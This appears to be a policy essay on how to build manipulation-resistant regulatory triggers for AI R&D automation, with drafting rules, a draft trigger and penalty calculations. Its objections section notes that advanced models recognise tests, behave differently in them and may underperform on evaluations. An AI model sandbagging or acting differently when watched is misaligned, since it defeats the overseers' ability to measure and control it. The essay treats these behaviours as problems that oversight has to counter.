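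In the United States, the main replacement is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the New York Federal Reserve calculates from actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds. To move it, a bank has to lend or borrow at a bad rate. That can still pay if the bank gains more on its other contracts, but it costs far more than reporting a different number. Because bonds back the loans, SOFR is also a weaker measure of how much lenders trust the banks.

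### Which AI inputs resemble transactions

Some AI inputs leave records with a second party, as SOFR loans do. Others are a developer's own estimates, like LIBOR answers.

| Input | Closer to | How a developer could still move it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and chip purchases | Transaction | Spread the work across suppliers, or use chips it already owns |
| Research payroll | Transaction | Reclassify staff or hire contractors |
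| An evaluator's test of an internal model | Transaction | Hand over a weaker model |
| Share of compute spent on AI research | Between the two | Relabel jobs, since bills show only the total |
| The developer's own test scores | Submission | Choose the test or the best attempt |
| Staff estimates of their speed-up | Submission | Change the wording or the sample |
| Share of progress due to AI | Submission | Change the assumptions |

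*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, which are spread across this table. It suggests that outsiders start by estimating the number of researchers and the distribution of compute from public sources. Two of the other measures, on productivity gains and on AI's role in important decisions, rely on staff surveys.

A trigger for R&D acceleration can't use transactions alone, because bills show how much computing a developer bought but not how capable its models became or whether AI did the research. The drafter can still give the developer's submissions less influence and replace the most important ones with an outsider's measurements.

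Developers could also publish more measurements without being bound by any of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published measures of automation but has not proposed levels at which they would trigger limits.

### Seven drafting rules

The drafter should fix every metric and test set before anyone knows the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 with 25 later ones, whose researchers had declared in advance which outcome would count. The share that found a benefit fell from 57 to 8 percent. Other changes may have contributed, but 12 of the later trials found a benefit on a measure other than the declared one, and researchers who could choose afterwards might have reported those trials as successes.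 A developer near a trigger would instead look for a measure on which its model had barely improved. Fixed tests become too easy as models improve, so the drafter should have harder questions written in advance and kept secret until the old ones stop being useful.

Developers should also have to state whether they ran each test, even if the result stays confidential, so that outsiders can distinguish a withheld result from a test that was never run. This requirement could discourage testing, so the trigger has to list the required tests and treat a skipped one as missing data.

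The trigger should treat missing or late data as falling at the unfavourable end of the plausible range. American pollution law already works this way. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out what a plant operator must enter when a sulphur dioxide monitor stops recording.

| Share of hours with valid data | Length of gap | Value the operator must enter |
|---|---|---|
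| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to under 90% | Any | The highest of the last 720 valid hours |
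| Under 80% | Any | The highest concentration the plant could produce |

If an operator has no valid earlier data, eCFR also requires the highest possible value. A short breakdown therefore adds little to the pollution a careful operator must report, while an operator whose monitor often fails has to report more than it probably emits.

AI developers have already applied similar reasoning to themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold. As a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed one for chemical and biological weapons. But if this became a general rule, a developer could suffer for an unintentional fault. Someone other than the developer would also have to set the plausible range in advance.

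A trigger should combine inputs that different parties control. Suppose two independent evaluators estimate a developer's R&D acceleration at 2.2 and 2.3, and the developer's staff survey gives 1.3. The mean is 1.93, just below a threshold of 2, so the low survey result keeps the trigger off. The median is 2.2, and the developer could push it below 2 only if it controlled a second input as well as the survey.

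In *From Means to Medians*, Hernando-Veciana (2025) works out when the mean or the median is better for financial benchmarks. The mean is harder to manipulate when large distortions cost disproportionately more than small ones. The median is better when tampering with an input costs the same however far someone moves it. Rewording a survey seems to fit the second case. Hernando-Veciana would also give less weight to inputs that are cheap to distort. The median's drawback for an AI trigger is delay, because a median of three inputs can't cross the threshold until two of them do.

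An outsider should confirm the decisive input, the one whose plausible error could by itself change whether the estimate crosses the threshold. If the estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, almost any input could be decisive, but if the estimate is 1.2, only the list of models may be. Checking one figure well takes less work than checking everything, but it still requires an evaluator with suitable access terms, and few organisations can do it.

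Nobody should be able to change a metric shortly before a decision that depends on it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced changes in the safety frameworks of seven developers. In revisions that came with some explanation, the explanation did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, moved or removed them. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once gave "2x" the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. A later version refers only to "historical rates", although its announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened".

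Zhu used AI models for much of the coding and had no second human coder, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Readers can easily check the DeepMind change by comparing the two texts. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which California's duty to justify changes doesn't require. A trigger should also delay any change from taking effect. If the change corrects a flawed metric, the administrator would have to keep using the old version during the delay, but could publish results under both.

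Finally, the trigger needs a date on which someone decides whether it has fired, whatever data have arrived. Without one, a developer can postpone the decision by promising better figures. A deadline does little if missing it has no consequence. American law required many clinical trials to post results within a year, with fines of $10,000 a day, but *The TrialsTracker* found that only about one in five complied and that the regulator had never imposed a fine. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives a more recent and higher rate of 77 percent for trials under a federal mandate, compared with 46 percent in its own sample. A legal duty seems to help even when nobody enforces it, though many results are still missing. With a fixed date, the administrator will sometimes decide on poor evidence and have to correct the decision later.

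### A draft trigger and three developers

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) drafts a trigger that fires when a company's progress is at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. It takes the factor of five from OpenAI's safety framework, as the least demanding threshold that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could all accept.

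They tested it on Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4. The trigger did not fire, but it would have with a threshold of 2.

Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline period. If progress speeds up by 50 percent every year and each year's pace is compared with the previous year's, the ratio is always 1.5. After four years, progress would be about five times as fast as at the start, but a trigger set at a ratio of 2 would never have fired.

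They also acknowledge that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. Suppose it has a model 30 points better than the one it released 120 days ago. Its progress would be 5.6 times the trend if it released the new model today, but waiting another 15 days would bring the ratio below 5. The following draft avoids this by counting models from the date staff first use them, and uses the public index's trend of 14 points a year as its baseline.

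1. The trigger covers any developer with a public model within 14 points of the best public score, or with computing power equal to more than 100,000 H100 chips.
2. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the developer lists every model its staff use, with dates of first use, and states which required tests it ran. It gives an evaluator access to the strongest model.
3. The evaluator scores that model on a test set fixed in advance. Changes to the test set take effect two quarters after their publication.
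4. Cloud companies and chip suppliers send their bills directly to the administrator. If the bills point to a large training run that the developer can't account for, its score for the quarter counts as missing.
5. A developer with no confirmed score for a quarter counts as having gained 14 points in it. A later confirmed score replaces this figure.
6. On day 60, the administrator adds the gains from the last two quarters. The trigger fires if they total 14 points or more, which is twice the baseline rate.
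7. Once it fires, the developer may not use a stronger model for AI research until the evaluator has reviewed its safeguards. The review takes at most 30 days once the developer has supplied the data.

The assumed gain of 14 points is slightly higher than the fastest pace that Anterola and colleagues calculated, about 13.5 points a quarter between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Assuming 14 points also guarantees that a quarter with missing data fires the trigger.

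Suppose three developers have each gained 5 points in each of the last two quarters.

| | Reports fully | Reports the second quarter late | Never reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain counted on day 60 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 14 = 19 | 14 + 14 = 28 |
| Does the trigger fire? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What happens next | Nothing | The evaluator confirms the score on day 75, the total drops to 10 and the restriction ends | The restriction stays until the developer reports |

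The developer that reports late loses 15 days, and the one that doesn't report can't use a stronger model for research at all. If all three had gained 8 points a quarter, the trigger would have fired for each of them on day 60. A developer therefore can't delay the trigger by withholding bad news, and it has good reason to report good news on time.

### The penalty for hiding a model

The draft does not stop a developer from leaving its best model off the list and giving the evaluator a weaker one. The administrator would receive a complete-looking report and have no gap to fill. Preventing this takes a penalty, and its size depends on the chance of discovery:

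penalty > gain from hiding / chance of discovery

If three months' delay is worth $500 million to the developer and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion. If the chance is 80 percent, it must exceed $625 million. These figures assume that the developer keeps its gain even if it is caught. If discovery comes early enough to cancel the gain, the penalty can be smaller.

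| Chance of discovery | Penalty must exceed | If discovery also cancels the gain | Yearly revenue needed for a 3% fine to reach the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | $83 billion |
| 40% | $1.25 billion | $750 million | $42 billion |
| 80% | $625 million | $125 million | $21 billion |

The last column uses the EU's limit on fines. California's maximum of $1 million would be too small to cancel the gain from withholding data, even if discovery were certain. Copying the current American fine for unreported clinical trials would not be enough either. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives that fine as $14,724 per study per day, which comes to $1.3 million over 90 days. A daily fine would have to be about $5.6 million to cancel the gain.

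Large developers could probably pay the penalty, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI companies would be unable to cover their liabilities. It is less certain that a regulator would demand billions. If it imposed the penalty in only half the cases it discovered, a developer's chance of being penalized would fall from 20 to 10 percent, and the penalty would have to double to $5 billion to keep withholding data unprofitable.

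It is therefore better to raise the chance of discovery than the maximum fine. Suppliers' bills and employees both help expose withheld data. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends rewarding and protecting people who report wrongdoing, but warns that very high sanctions could make AI companies more resistant to future regulation.

A developer that has already hidden a model also needs a reason to admit it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours, which reduce penalties for companies that find a violation through an audit, disclose it promptly and correct it. Suppose the full penalty is $4 billion and the chance of discovery is 20 percent. After one month, the developer has gained about $167 million. Hiding the model for two more months would bring in another $333 million but carry an expected penalty of $800 million, for an average loss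 of $467 million. A reduced penalty below $467 million would therefore give the developer a reason to confess. The reduced penalty must also exceed $167 million, or companies could profit by hiding a model for a month and then confessing.

### Jason Abaluck's forecasting tripwire

The economist Jason Abaluck has proposed a tripwire based on forecasting models with inside access. Such a trigger could fire before a developer reaches a dangerous level, whereas the draft above requires two quarters of measured progress. Anthropic's threshold also covers an expected doubling, but the company's managers make that prediction instead of a forecasting model.

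Inside access would remove much of the lag in public data, but the forecasts would still depend on what the developer supplies. Suppose the tripwire fires when the chance of a doubling within six months exceeds 50 percent. The forecasting model gives 60 percent when it has every internal score, but only 45 percent when the newest score is missing and it relies on older trends. The developer can keep the tripwire from firing by delaying that score. The administrator could prevent this by running the forecast with the missing score set at the top of its plausible range.

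The forecasting model also needs past cases to learn from, and developers hold most of the records of their internal progress. If the model is an AI system from one of the companies it monitors, that company controls another part of the process. The administrator could use several systems from different suppliers, take the median of their forecasts and fix which versions it will use before each decision.

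It is harder to tell whether the forecasts are accurate. If the tripwire fires and the developer slows down, nobody learns whether the predicted doubling would have happened. The administrator can test the models on questions that trigger no action, such as next quarter's scores. Good results on these questions are encouraging, but they don't prove that the models can predict a sudden acceleration unlike anything in their data. For now, a forecast would work better as a reason to start a review early than as the only basis for a restriction.

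### Objections

Random error in the scores will set off some false alarms. Suppose each score has a typical error of 1.75 points, about what the published range for Gemini 3 Pro implies. If the trigger compared scores three months apart, a developer progressing at the normal rate would appear to be progressing twice as fast in about 8 percent of quarters. Five such developers would produce one or two false alarms a year. With scores six months apart, as in the draft, random error would cause a false alarm roughly once every 20 years.

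Longer comparisons don't remove every false alarm. A developer that starts using one new model a year, each 14 points better than the last, is progressing normally but would fire the draft trigger every time. Comparing scores a year apart would fix this, but the trigger might then take a year to detect a real doubling. Keeping the consequence mild is a partial solution. At $500 million for three months, a 30-day review costs the developer up to about $167 million, which is a lot for a false alarm but much less than the cost of an indefinite halt.

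Another objection is that triggers punish the developer that publishes, while rivals that publish nothing escape notice. Counting missing data against a developer answers this for every developer the rule covers, and a safe harbour helps those that report their own mistakes. Neither measure works on a company in a country that hasn't adopted the rule, or on one whose computing power nobody has noticed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) concedes that its proposed first steps towards supervision would bind only those willing to be bound and are no substitute for law. Without an agreement between governments, this part of the objection has no adequate answer, and a developer that complies may fall behind one that can't be made to comply.

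The burden on small companies is easier to limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that stronger reporting and auditing are most justified for companies at the frontier of AI research capabilities, or above some meaningful capability threshold. The draft exempts companies that are both well behind the best public model and short of computing power. The administrator would have to update the list every quarter, because a company 14 points behind and improving by 28 points a year would catch up within a year if the leaders improved by only 14. For small companies that are still covered, *Who Can Say No?* suggests shared supervisory services. Large companies can struggle with paperwork too, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the danger of reporting fatigue. A short form with a few decisive figures is therefore better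 than a long one that staff fill in carelessly.

Developers will also optimise for the metric. Companies usually train models to score well on tests, but a company near this trigger would want its model to score badly. The model might score badly without being told to. Chan and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. An evaluator can keep the questions secret and briefly train the model on similar tasks to reveal abilities it isn't showing.

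A developer can also focus its progress on skills that the test doesn't cover, as may have happened with the internal-only model in Anthropic's August report. A second test of research ability that could fire the trigger by itself would catch that case. But the developer knows what both tests measure and can shift its effort to skills that neither covers. Evaluators can add tests as they discover the gaps, but a rule that fixes its tests in advance will always lag behind these shifts.
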